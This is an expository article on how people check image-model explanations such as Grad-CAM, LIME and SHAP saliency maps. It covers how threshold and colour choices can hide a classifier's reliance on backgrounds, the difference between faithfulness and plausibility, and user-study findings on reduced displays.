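# Human validation of model explanations: visualisation, threshold tuning and misleading simplification

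## What it means for a person to check a model explanation

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a species, through too many calculations for anyone to follow by reading them. An explanation is a computed account of why the model gave that output. For image models, it is usually a picture. Many workflows include a human validation step, in which a person inspects, adjusts, accepts or rejects the explanation.

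*Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface for explaining how a model identifies birds. A slider controls how much of the photograph the explanation highlights, starting with only the most important regions and adding more as the viewer moves it. The 24 participants worked with mock-up explanations and had to name the most and least important parts of the bird. An engineer checking a real classifier could use the same slider. She might move it until the highlighted area covers the bird and little else, decide that this looks right, and go on to the next photograph. Whether she has checked anything depends on how the picture was produced and on what she wanted to find out.

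### From the model to the verdict

Four things happen on the way to her verdict: a method computes the attribution, someone reduces it, software draws it, and she judges it.

An attribution is a number that a method assigns to each part of an input, or to each internal component of a model, for its contribution to an output. A saliency map is an attribution for every pixel or region of an image, and software usually draws it as a heatmap over the photograph. Someone chooses both the method and the output to explain. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, applied their method to a photograph of a cat and a dog. The map marked the cat when they asked about the class "tiger cat" and the dog when they asked about "boxer". Less visible choices include the network layer used to compute the map. They used a late layer, whereas Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*,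 used the first layer when they compared Grad-CAM with other methods.

The engineer's slider belongs to the reducing stage. It sets a threshold, the cut-off below which parts of the explanation are hidden. Applying a threshold turns a saliency map into a binary mask, in which each part is either shown or hidden. There is no standard cut-off. Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15% of the map's maximum to draw a box around an object, while *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) cut Grad-CAM maps at 0.5 before comparing them with the object's outline. A reduced view is any display that leaves out part of what the method computed, whether by thresholding, grouping, averaging or summarising.

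Whoever draws the explanation also has to choose how much detail to show. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) distinguishes, in rising order of detail, a binary mask, a contour drawing with a few lines of equal value, and a heatmap with a continuous colour scale. Panigrahi and colleagues dropped the colour scale for their slider because a mask on top of it would have made the bird hard to see.

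The final step, judging, has three parts in Zhao and colleagues' account. A person first perceives the image and the drawn saliency, then assesses how well the two align, and then draws a conclusion about the model. Judging requires choosing criteria. For alignment, Zhao and colleagues required that the salient regions cover most of the object, stay mostly within it, and include its most characteristic parts. The engineer used similar criteria without writing them down.

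In most tools, a designer decides in advance how to compute, simplify and draw the explanation, and the viewer only judges it. A slider lets the viewer make one of those choices, so the viewer adjusts the evidence while judging it.

### How three common methods produce their numbers

Grad-CAM works on convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through layers of filters. Each filter produces a grid of numbers that records where in the image the filter responded. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for the chosen class would change with each number in a grid, and averages these values to get one weight per filter. It then multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together and sets every negative total to zero, which removes evidence against the class before anyone sets a threshold. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues tested, the result was a coarse map of 14 by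 14 cells. Software stretches this map to the size of the photograph, and the stretching gives a Grad-CAM heatmap its smooth edges.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, needs no access to the inside of the model. For an image it works as follows:

1. It divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels.
2. It greys out random sets of patches and runs the model on each altered picture.
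3. It fits a simple weighted sum that predicts the model's output from which patches were present, and gives more influence to pictures that resemble the original.
4. It allows at most K patches to have a weight, and those weights are the explanation.

K was 10 in the paper's image examples. LIME thus does part of its reducing while it computes.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts from a base value, the output to expect when nothing is known about the input. It then adds the features one at a time and records how much each changes the expected output. Because the order matters, SHAP averages over all possible orders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's score for "waterbird" is 0.2 with nothing known, 0.5 with only the webbed feet known, 0.7 with only the water background known, and 0.9 with both. The feet add 0.3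 if they come first and 0.2 if they come second, so their attribution is 0.25. The water adds 0.5 or 0.4, which gives 0.45. The base value and the attributions add up to the output:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ = 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.9

The same sum holds for any number of features. A bar chart that omits the smaller attributions no longer adds up to the output unless it shows the remainder. Exact computation is slow because the number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature, so practical versions of SHAP approximate the values.

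### Three jobs that are easy to confuse

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is how reasonable it looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers often confuse the two and that this is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that is convincing but wrong about the model.

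A person reading a model's explanation may be trying to judge whether the explanation is faithful to the model, whether the model is sound, or how to decide the case at hand. Success at one of these tasks does not imply success at the others.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. When people look, they report its plausibility. Experimental evidence is consistent with this. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some saliency methods produce maps that depend neither on the model nor on the data it learned from, and compared them to edge detectors, which trace outlines in a picture without any model. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes an example with a handwritten zero, where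 most methods gave very similar maps for a properly trained model and for one trained on random labels, so a viewer would have approved both.

Even when an explanation method responds to the model, its picture can reassure a viewer for the wrong reason. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. Grad-CAM maps for the two animals still located them correctly. The researchers took this as a sign of robustness, and it shows that the network retained information about where the animals were. But someone who saw only the dog map could not have known that the network's answer was "airliner".

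Testing faithfulness requires an intervention. One can cover parts of the image and check whether the score falls when those parts are bright on the map. On this test, Guided Grad-CAM, a finer-grained variant, reached a rank correlation of 0.261, compared with 0.168 for an older method, but the agreement is still weak. One can also set up a case where the right answer is known. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) uses a bird-species classifier to simulate a model that exploits accidental artifacts in its images, and examines whether saliency maps find them. However, Nielsen and colleagues found that two popular scores, one that removes the most important pixels step by step and one that restores them, contradict each other. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem because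 the available measures rest on different assumptions.

When a person uses an explanation to judge the model, an explanation that looks wrong may be the useful one. Researchers made the Waterbirds dataset by pasting birds onto pictures of water or land, to study models that rely on the background (*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, 2026). In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), the Grad-CAM maps of a conventionally trained classifier spread far into the background. *AttributionScanner* (2024), a visual tool for model validation, revealed groups of images in which a bird classifier relied on water or land. If the engineer's model has this fault, a faithful map will mark the water as well as the bird. If the bird's attribution values are higher than the water's, she can raise the threshold until the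 water disappears, but this hides the fault she needed to see.

There is fair evidence that people can detect a model's fault when an explanation makes it visible. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, 10 trusted the classifier after seeing its predictions, and 3 did after also seeing the explanations. The number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25. The group was small, and the students answered the same questions twice, which may have prompted some to reconsider. In a practical case, Selvaraju and colleagues used visual maps to show that a classifier of doctors and nurses relied on faces and hairstyles. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training images, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

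However, a map that looks normal does not rule out a problem with the model. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* found that the maps of different models overlapped with the objects to a similar degree, although tests with added noise had shown large differences in how sensitive the models were to the foreground.

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trust in a model from trust in a single prediction. A doctor deciding about one patient is concerned with the prediction, and an explanation can help with that decision even if it isn't faithful to how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to reject answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions.

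Zhao and colleagues describe a saliency map that fits a beagle well while the model's output is "grass". The viewer wrongly infers that the model recognised the dog. People are also poor judges of which explanations help them. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to decide whether plates of food exceeded a given share of fat, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants recognised the AI's errors better when the explanation showed similar plates, but they preferred and trusted more the explanation that listed ingredients. Their preference therefore did not protect them from overreliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong.

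### Three levels of evaluation

Researchers testing whether an explanation method works have to choose how closely the test resembles real use. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sets out three levels of testing that the field still uses.

Application-grounded evaluation has real users perform a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with the help of an explanation. It directly tests whether the system serves its purpose, but it is slow and expensive. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. A typical example is the simulation task, in which a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people and computes a proxy, such as how few features an explanation contains. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly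 when earlier studies with people have validated the proxy, the method is immature, or experiments on people would be unethical.

A result at one level may not hold at another. When Buçinca and colleagues turned their food task into a simulation task, participants preferred the similar plates, the opposite of their preference when they made the decision themselves. The same caution applies to automatic scores. One common score applies a threshold to turn a saliency map into a binary mask, then measures the mask's overlap with an outline of the object. This score measures plausibility, even though it involves no participants, because a person decided what the object was.

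Tests with people are also rare. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database and could confirm a human evaluation in 128 of them, or 0.7%. They relied on keywords in titles and abstracts and must have missed some evaluations, but they point out that even a tenfold undercount would only bring the share to 7%. In some of these evaluations, researchers asked participants little more than whether they thought the method was explainable.

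### Too much detail and too little

One worry in designing these displays is that people cannot take in a full explanation, so it has to be cut down to be usable. Ribeiro and colleagues thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to understand a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, and suggested that K, the number of features shown, could be set as high as the user can handle. Panigrahi and colleagues cite studies in which heatmap viewers wanted the extremes and found the colours in between distracting, and others in which long lists of concepts overwhelmed people.

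A display may leave out what mattered to the model. Selvaraju and colleagues concede that a fully faithful explanation would be the entire description of the model, which nobody could read. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that every explanation is an approximation that loses information, so on some inputs it will differ from what the model did. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use, rather than whether it is faithful. Applying a threshold loses more information, and the resulting mask hides this loss because a region just under the cut-off looks the same as a region with no importance.

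## Formal analysis: what a threshold keeps and what it hides

Anyone who has the attribution values can calculate how much of them a display omits, without recruiting participants. The amount omitted depends mostly on the cut-off and the rule that turns values into colours, although some information has usually been lost before anyone adjusts the cut-off.

### From values to colours

Zhao and colleagues describe masks and heatmaps with one rule. They first scale the values of a saliency map so that they lie between 0 and 1. Two settings, p₀ and p₁, then determine how brightly to draw a value t:

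- if t ≤ p₀, the brightness is 0
- if t > p₁, the brightness is 1
- in between, the brightness is (t − p₀) / (p₁ − p₀)

With p₀ = 0.2 and p₁ = 0.8, a value of 0.35 gets a brightness of 0.25. Values up to 0.2 all look like zero, and values of 0.8 and above all look like 1. So a heatmap can also have a threshold, which here hides differences at both ends of the scale. As p₀ and p₁ move closer together, the range with visible gradations shrinks, and when p₀ = p₁ the heatmap becomes a binary mask.

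Lowering p₁ can help when a few pixels have extreme values, which take up the bright end of the colour scale and make the rest of the map look uniformly dark. A lower p₁ spreads the colours over the values that most pixels have. For contour drawings, Zhao and colleagues leave the colour scale unchanged (p₀ = 0, p₁ = 1), choose a base level, and draw five lines at evenly spaced levels from there up to the maximum. Their user study, which the next section describes, varied all these settings.

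### Where to cut

A fixed value is only one way to define a cut-off. Four others are common:

- **Top k:** show the k parts with the highest values.
- **Top area:** show the highest-valued 20% of the pixels, for example.
- **Fraction of the maximum:** show every part whose value is at least, say, half the highest value.
- **Cumulative share:** add up the values from the highest down and stop as soon as the sum reaches a chosen share of the total, such as 80%. This gives the smallest set that accounts for that share.

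All four show the highest-ranked parts first and differ only in where they stop. On a single map, someone could adjust any of them to give nearly the same view as any other. Their views differ more when the same setting is used on many maps. If a map is flat, with ten regions each holding 10% of the attribution, a cut at half the maximum shows all ten regions, an 80% cumulative rule shows eight, and a top-three rule shows an arbitrary three. If a map is peaked, with one region holding 91% and the other nine holding 1% each, half the maximum and the 80% rule both show one region, while the top-three rule adds two that hardly matter.

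Selvaraju and colleagues set the threshold at 15% of the maximum, but other papers use different fractions. *Semantic-Aware Graph Matching Mechanism for Multi-Label Image Recognition* (2023) keeps everything above 20%, a figure it chose empirically. For radar images, *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) reports satisfactory results at 45%, but also finds that the best of three cut-offs differs from image to image and that a fixed one may do poorly on some of them. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) finds that the best threshold differs greatly between datasets and network architectures. Some explanation methods also produce much flatter maps than others, so there is little reason to expect a cut-off from one paper to suit another model.

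The type of rule can change which explanation method looks best. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) compares methods by drawing a box around the highlighted area in about 50,000 photographs and counting the boxes that overlap too little with the true box. With a cut on the scaled value, the error rate was 44.0% for the paper's own method and 46.1% for a rival, excitation backpropagation. With a cumulative rule, the rival improved to 38.7% and the paper's method only to 43.1%. Each method was tuned to its best setting under each rule, so poor tuning does not explain the reversal.

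Top k has a further weakness when the parts are internal components of a model. It scores each part separately, so it cannot detect that the second part repeats the first. In *Less is More*, Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024) started from a method that draws a separate map for every neuron, about 8,000 maps per photograph for their network. The ten most relevant neurons tended to highlight the same feature of the bird. When the researchers instead combined the top 300 maps mathematically into ten, the result was a much closer match to the features that bird experts use. Pruning attribution graphs, which trace influence between the internal features of a language model, involves the same choice of cut-off.

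### A perfect fit that hides the background

Let S be the shown area of a mask, G the area of the object, and |S| the size of S. The overlap S∩G is the part of the shown area that lies on the object, and the union S∪G is everything that belongs to either. Three measures of how well a mask fits the object are in common use:

- object coverage = |S∩G| / |G|, the fraction of the object that the mask shows
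- saliency coverage = |S∩G| / |S|, the fraction of the mask that lies on the object
- intersection over union (IoU) = |S∩G| / |S∪G|, which reaches 1 only when the mask and the object coincide

*Shared Interest* (2021) introduced this set of measures to find patterns in a model's behaviour. According to the paper, a high IoU on a correctly classified image indicates that the model's reasoning closely matches human reasoning. High saliency coverage can mean that the model relies on part of the object, and high object coverage can mean that it relies on the object and other parts of the image.

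An invented example shows how far these readings depend on the cut-off. Suppose a photograph of a bird divides into ten regions of equal size, with these shares of the total attribution:

0.24, 0.18, 0.12, 0.10, 0.09, 0.08, 0.07, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03

The first three regions cover exactly the bird and together have 54% of the attribution, while the other seven are background and have the remaining 46%.

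| Rule | Regions shown | Attribution shown | Object coverage | Saliency coverage | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of lowest and highest value (0.135) | 2 | 42% | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Half the maximum (0.12) | 3 | 54% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30% of the maximum (0.072) | 6 | 81% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% cumulative share | 6 | 81% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20% of the maximum (0.048) | 8 | 93% | 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

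A cut at half the maximum shows only the three bird regions. Its IoU is 1, but it hides 46% of the attribution, all of it on the background. The 80% cumulative rule needs six regions, because the first five add up to only 73%. Three of the six are background, which lowers the IoU to 0.5.

If the attribution is faithful, this model depends heavily on the background, and the view with the lower IoU shows this. A program that searches for the highest IoU will stop at half the maximum, and so will the engineer if she moves her slider until only the bird is highlighted, because that threshold meets the standard each is using.

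The result also depends on whether the rule keeps values equal to the threshold. The third region lies exactly on the cut-off, at half the maximum. The table is based on a rule that keeps such values, so the region stays in the mask. The display rule of Zhao and colleagues shows only values above p₁, so it would remove the region and lower the IoU to 0.67.

Zhao and colleagues set the threshold at the midpoint of the lowest and highest values to compute the three measures, whereas *Shared Interest* used the mean plus one standard deviation. In the example, both rules show only the first two regions. Saliency coverage is then 1 and object coverage 0.67, which would suggest that the model relies on part of the bird. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold can be critical for the numbers, but expect it to matter less for ranking images and less still for sorting them into coarse groups.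 That is reasonable when maps have a similar spread of values, but the reversal between explanation methods above suggests it is less safe when the spreads differ.

A cumulative rule has the advantage that readers can tell from its setting how much of the attribution is missing. But 80% of the attribution is 80% of the model's reliance only if the values are proportional to their effect on the output. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, tested this on a bird classifier by masking the image patch by patch and correlating each patch's value with the change in the class score. For Grad-CAM the correlation was 0.35. When they started from a blurred image and revealed the patches instead, it was −0.12. They also showed that, to the network, the masked and blurred images are unlike anything in the training data, so the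 low correlations may partly reflect unusual behaviour on unfamiliar images. Even so, a caption such as "80% of influence shown" would imply more precision than the values support.

### Different maps, same mask

Suppose a second model gives the three bird regions 0.44, 0.33 and 0.23 of its attribution and the background nothing. Half its maximum is 0.22, so the same cut-off shows only the three bird regions. The two masks are identical, so nobody can tell from them that one model has almost half its attribution on the background and the other has none. An 80% cumulative rule would distinguish the models, because it shows six regions for the first and three for the second.

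In an example with real images, Gomez and colleagues changed the values in one saliency map without changing their order, producing four maps that ranged from a diffuse glow to a tight spot. Any top-k or top-area rule gives the same mask for all four. So does any test that uses only the order of the values, including the popular score computed by removing the most important pixels step by step. To measure the difference, they proposed sparsity, which is the highest value divided by the mean after scaling the map from 0 to 1. Sparsity is 3.0 for the first bird model above and 4.4 for the second. Printing it next to a mask would at least show that the underlying maps differ, though not where.

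### Losses that no slider can undo

In all these cases the full map still exists, so lowering the threshold brings the hidden regions back. Other information is lost before thresholding and is missing even from the complete heatmap.

Scaling each map to its own maximum hides how strongly the regions affected the class score. Gomez and colleagues scale maps this way because methods produce values in very different ranges, and the brightest point in every map becomes 1. If the strongest region in one photograph raised the class score by 5 and the strongest region in another raised it by 0.05, the two would look equally bright, and a viewer comparing the maps may mistake a trivial influence for a strong one. The shares in the ten-region example have the same limitation, since they show how the attribution is divided but not how much there was.

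Using one scale for all images preserves the comparison between them, but a single extreme value can darken every other image. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) used such a scale in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, dividing all their maps by the highest value in the whole test set. *Visual Sound Localization in the Wild by Cross-Modal Interference Erasing* (2022), which uses maps to find the objects in a picture that make a sound, compares thresholds based on a constant, on one map's maximum, on the maximum across a batch of maps, and on averages. According to the paper, one very high value caused by noise can set an unreasonable threshold and remove regions that do contain objects. A constant threshold does not solve the problem either, because an object stands out mostly by its contrast with the rest of the map.

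Dropping negative values loses the evidence against the output. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model starts from a base value of 0.2 for "waterbird". The feet add 0.5, the water adds 0.3, and a branch subtracts 0.4, so the output is 0.6. A display without negative values shows only the base value, the feet and the water, which add up to 1.0. The viewer cannot tell that anything counted against "waterbird", or what it was. Grad-CAM already drops negative totals. Lobet and Chiaromonte also set negative gradients to zero for their Grad-CAM maps, which they describe as common practice and which gave them the best results. They scored the maps by how well the maps picked out the right shape, so these results do not measure how much evidence was lost.

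A highlighted region can even count against the output it appears to support. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* shows a photograph of a truck in which a rival method highlighted the back bumper. Blurring a box around the bumper raised the model's score for "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850.

Finally, a single number per region can't show interactions, where the effect of one part depends on another. Suppose one model gives "waterbird" a score of 1 if the image contains both webbed feet and water, and 0 otherwise. A second model adds 0.5 for the feet and 0.5 for the water, whether or not the other is present. SHAP gives the feet and the water 0.5 each in both models, because in the first one each part adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, which average to 0.5. The heatmaps would be identical, but covering the water would lower the first model's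 score to 0 and the second's to 0.5. An engineer needs to know this difference to tell whether the classifier would still work for a waterbird on land. To find it, she would have to cover the regions separately and together and compare the outputs.

### Choosing the threshold on held-out data or on the test set

Researchers who have reference outlines can have a program search for the threshold, but which images it searches on matters. Held-out data here means images set aside for choosing settings, separate from the test images used to calculate the reported score.

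Kondapaneni and colleagues chose their cut-offs using held-out data. They had an annotator outline the features that a bird guide uses to identify five species, such as the white wing stripes of the Bohemian waxwing. On a scale from 0 to 255, they tried seven cut-offs between 0 and 250 and kept the one with the highest average IoU for each explanation method and species. Even in this coarse search, the best cut-off varied a good deal. For Grad-CAM, it was 100 for the cedar waxwing and 200 for all three sparrows. For their own method, it was never above 50. A single cut-off for all methods would have put some of them at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to the quality of their maps.

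Lobet and Chiaromonte compared Grad-CAM with networks that build each prediction directly from a map of pixel weights, using artificial images in which the model had to detect triangles. They chose the threshold that best separated triangle pixels from the others on the same 1,000 test images they used for the reported score. They did not tune on training data because that would assume access to correct attribution maps during training, which they wanted to avoid for most of their models. A separate set of annotated images, used only to choose the threshold, would have avoided both this assumption and tuning on the test set.

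Tuning on the test set inflates the score because it selects the threshold that happens to work best on those images. Suppose two thresholds are equally good, with a true score of 0.70, and that chance moves each measured score up or down by 0.02, independently and with equal probability. The higher of the two measured scores will be 0.72 three times out of four and 0.68 otherwise, for an average of 0.71. Choosing the higher score therefore adds 0.01 on average, even though neither threshold is better than the other. A threshold chosen from the same candidates using other images can never score higher on the test set than the one chosen on the test set, and it will often score lower.

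*A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues, 2024) reports how much results change when the threshold is chosen on validation data instead of the test set. It covers classifiers trained only on class names, whose saliency maps are then used to draw boxes around objects. With CAM, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, 70.40% of bird photographs got an acceptable box when the threshold came from the test set, and 69.20% when it came from validation data. With another method, ADL, the share fell from 75.83% to 72.73%. On a larger and more varied collection of photographs, the difference for CAM was only 0.18 percentage points. These differences are modest, but papers sometimes claim progress based on gains no larger.

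A second reason to distrust test-set tuning, unrelated to luck, is that users won't have the correct outlines for new images, so they can't tune the threshold in the same way. Lobet and Chiaromonte recognise this and also report results without any threshold, as well as how wide a range of thresholds gives good results. In their comparison, tuning favoured the rival method, Grad-CAM. Without a threshold, most of their own networks did considerably better than Grad-CAM, but with tuning only the enhanced versions kept up with it. Grad-CAM also scored highly over a much narrower range of thresholds, so someone adjusting the threshold by eye would be more likely to miss that range.

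Tuning a threshold on held-out images requires good reference outlines for those images. Murtaza and colleagues replaced hand-drawn boxes with automatic ones to avoid the work of annotation. Boxes from two pretrained models worked nearly as well as hand-drawn ones for birds. With boxes from a cruder technique, CAM's score was 61.20% when the threshold came from the test set and 22.79% when it came from the validation set. A threshold can also be set without references. Otsu's method, for example, splits the values into two groups so that they vary as little as possible within each group. In the ten-region example, it would show only two regions and cut off part of the bird, and Murtaza and colleagues found that it leads to low scores in practice.

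Choosing the threshold on separate data protects against a lucky fit, but it cannot correct a badly chosen target. *Cross-Spectral Feature Fusion for Multispectral Document Binarization* (2026), which separates ink from paper in images of documents, tries every threshold from 0.10 to 0.90 in steps of 0.01 on validation pages, fixes the best one, and only then applies it to unseen pages. The target suits that task because the user wants the correct outline of the ink. When the threshold is applied to an explanation of a bird classifier, however, fit with the bird's outline measures only plausibility. If the engineer's classifier uses the background in most of its photographs, as in the ten-region example, searching for the best IoU on held-out images will still select a threshold that hides the background.

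## Perception experiments: what people see and recognise in reduced images

We need experiments to find out how people see a reduced view. Some researchers ask people whether a display fits an object in a photograph, which is the judgement the engineer makes with her slider. Others show people only the highest-ranked regions of a picture and test whether they can still recognise it.

### Does the display fit the object?

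Zhao and colleagues recruited 90 people, of whom 49 came through the website Prolific and 41 were college students. Thirty judged binary masks, 30 judged contour drawings and 30 judged heatmaps, all made from Grad-CAM maps of the same set of photographs. The researchers picked maps with an imperfect fit because they expected people to accept a very good fit and reject a very bad one whatever the display type.

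Each participant completed 60 trials, each showing a photograph with the object outlined and a 3 by 3 grid with nine versions of one saliency map. Masks varied in their threshold, contour drawings in the level of their lowest line, and heatmaps in both ends of their colour scale. For masks and contours, the software divided the range from 0 to 1 into nine equal parts and drew a random value from each, so every grid ran from very generous to very strict settings. Participants selected every version that captured the object, if any, which gave a score from 0 to 9.

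The researchers first tried showing one display at a time, but the answers varied widely and depended strongly on the order of the maps. Someone who checks a batch of explanations usually sees them one after another, so they might accept a mediocre mask after a run of bad ones but reject the same mask after a run of good ones.

Display type had no significant effect on its own (F(2, 332) = 1.44), but it changed how strongly people responded to a better fit (F(2, 662) = 7, p = 0.0009). F compares the variation that a factor explains with the variation left over, and p is the probability of a result at least this strong if the factor had no effect. Each increase of 0.1 in IoU added an estimated 0.85 accepted versions for contour drawings, 0.80 for heatmaps and 0.44 for masks. Because the maps' IoU values reached only about 0.25, the steeper slope for contours adds at most about one accepted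 version out of nine compared with masks.

Responses to a photograph of a polar bear suggest a reason for the difference. One participant accepted six heatmaps of it, and another accepted three masks made from the same saliency map. In the heatmaps, the bear's waist was a darker stretch between two bright areas. The viewer seems to have tolerated this gap and ignored the weaker highlighting around the animal. The masks cut the bear in two. Contour drawings and heatmaps did not differ significantly, so a few lines may convey most of what people take from a continuous colour scale.

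People also more often accepted maps that overshot the object than maps that undershot it. The researchers counted a map as overshooting if it covered at least 75% of the object but no more than 25% of the highlighted area lay on it, and as undershooting in the reverse case. On average, participants accepted 3.59 versions of an overshooting map and 2.41 of an undershooting one. The effect of alignment type, which also included maps with a partial overlap, was significant (F(2, 5283) = 168, p < 0.0001). Participants accepted overshooting maps most often as contour drawings (4.24 versions on average) and heatmaps (3.90), and less often as masks (2.63).

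Zhao and colleagues conclude that people accept a poor fit as long as the highlighting covers the object. But the experiment's design may explain part of the difference in scores between overshooting and undershooting maps. Raising the threshold shrinks an overshooting map towards the object, and participants preferred higher thresholds for these maps and the lowest ones for undershooting maps. The score therefore also depends on how many of the nine threshold settings produce a good fit, and that number can differ between the two kinds of map even if viewers tolerate both errors equally.

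Maps that were nearly two-valued to begin with were also more acceptable. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is low when a map has few distinct levels and high when it has many. In the analysis of the 0-to-9 scores, the estimated effect was too uncertain to rely on (−0.479, with a margin of 0.801). The effect was clear when they predicted whether a participant would accept each version (−2.05 for masks and −1.85 for contour drawings, p < 0.0001 for both). These figures are changes in the log odds per unit of entropy, so an increase of 0.1 in entropy lowers the odds of acceptance by about 19% for masks and 17% for contours. A likely reason is that a nearly two-valued map hardly changes as the threshold moves, so if one version fits the object, most of the others do too.

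All these results are about plausibility. Participants saw the object's outline but not the model's output. The researchers had computed maps for each of the model's five most probable classes, so some maps explained a class other than the object's, and a participant could accept such a map because it covered the object. A faithful map from a bird classifier that relied on water would have failed the test. Zhao and colleagues chose this task to keep people's expectations about the model out of a study of perception.

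The entropy result suggests that a developer could make explanations more acceptable without making them more faithful, by pushing the values in a map towards 0 and 1 while keeping their order. Zhao and colleagues did not test this directly, because they compared different maps rather than sharpened versions of one map. They also built a prototype that predicts how likely viewers are to agree that each display setting fits the object. They stress that it does not identify a correct setting, so an engineer who used it to choose a threshold would be selecting for viewers' approval.

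### Recognising a picture from 5% of its area

That study always showed the whole photograph, but in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2024) hid most of each one. They used 60 photographs of six kinds of place, grouped into three types: objects (lighthouses and windmills), indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms) and landscapes (deserts and wheat fields). From each photograph they made four excerpts showing 5% of the area, with the rest blacked out.

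Two of the excerpts came from an earlier study with 25 people. The gaze excerpt showed where they had looked longest while classifying the photograph, and the drawing excerpt showed the area they had most often outlined as relevant. The other two excerpts came from explanations of a neural network trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, one made with Grad-CAM and the other with XRAI. XRAI computes a value for every pixel and then pools the values within areas of similar appearance, so its highlighting tends to follow visible edges.

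In the first experiment, 24 people saw a word such as "desert" for one second, then an image excerpt, and pressed a key to indicate whether the two matched. They took an average of 936 milliseconds with drawing excerpts (7.1% errors), 956 with gaze (6.0%), 968 with Grad-CAM (9.5%) and 1,104 with XRAI (13.2%). A weakness of this version was that a wrong word could come from any of the other five categories, so a participant who could not identify a dark square could still be sure that it was not a desert.

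The second experiment, with 24 new participants, closed this loophole by always taking the wrong word from the same type of picture, so "desert" could only appear with a desert or a wheat field. In the third, 32 people who had completed one of the first two experiments saw each excerpt with its correct label and rated how well it depicted the category, from 1 to 10. Finally, the researchers gave the excerpts to the network and recorded how often the correct category was among its top five predictions. The table gives the results of the second and third experiments and the network test.

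| Picture type | Source of the 5% | Response time (ms) | Errors | Rating | Network: right category in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Gaze | 900 | 4.0% | 9.4 | 35% |
| Objects | Drawing | 828 | 4.2% | 9.7 | 80% |
| Objects | Grad-CAM | 1,059 | 15.0% | 6.7 | 30% |
| Objects | XRAI | 947 | 7.5% | 8.6 | 50% |
| Indoor scenes | Gaze | 1,026 | 6.2% | 7.0 | 0% |
| Indoor scenes | Drawing | 995 | 9.0% | 6.8 | 0% |
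| Indoor scenes | Grad-CAM | 976 | 6.0% | 7.2 | 0% |
| Indoor scenes | XRAI | 1,292 | 16.2% | 4.5 | 0% |
| Landscapes | Gaze | 1,014 | 12.9% | 7.2 | 5% |
| Landscapes | Drawing | 947 | 10.4% | 7.0 | 15% |
| Landscapes | Grad-CAM | 1,002 | 15.0% | 7.0 | 15% |
| Landscapes | XRAI | 1,088 | 19.4% | 5.7 | 0% |

Which explanation method worked best depended on the type of picture. This interaction was significant for response times (F(6, 138) = 23.2, p < 0.001) and for errors (F(6, 138) = 10.6, p < 0.001). With Grad-CAM, people made twice as many errors on objects as with XRAI, but fewer than half as many on indoor scenes. For landscapes, the differences were smaller, and Grad-CAM's error rate did not differ significantly from that of any other method.

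Müller and colleagues inspected the excerpts and found likely reasons for these results. Grad-CAM often showed the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill and left out the top, which distinguishes them. In indoor scenes, XRAI tended to pick a single area with clear edges, such as the seat of a chair or a computer screen. An office screen shown without its surroundings looked like a dark square. Grad-CAM more often picked the dishes on a dining table, which show what kind of room it is.

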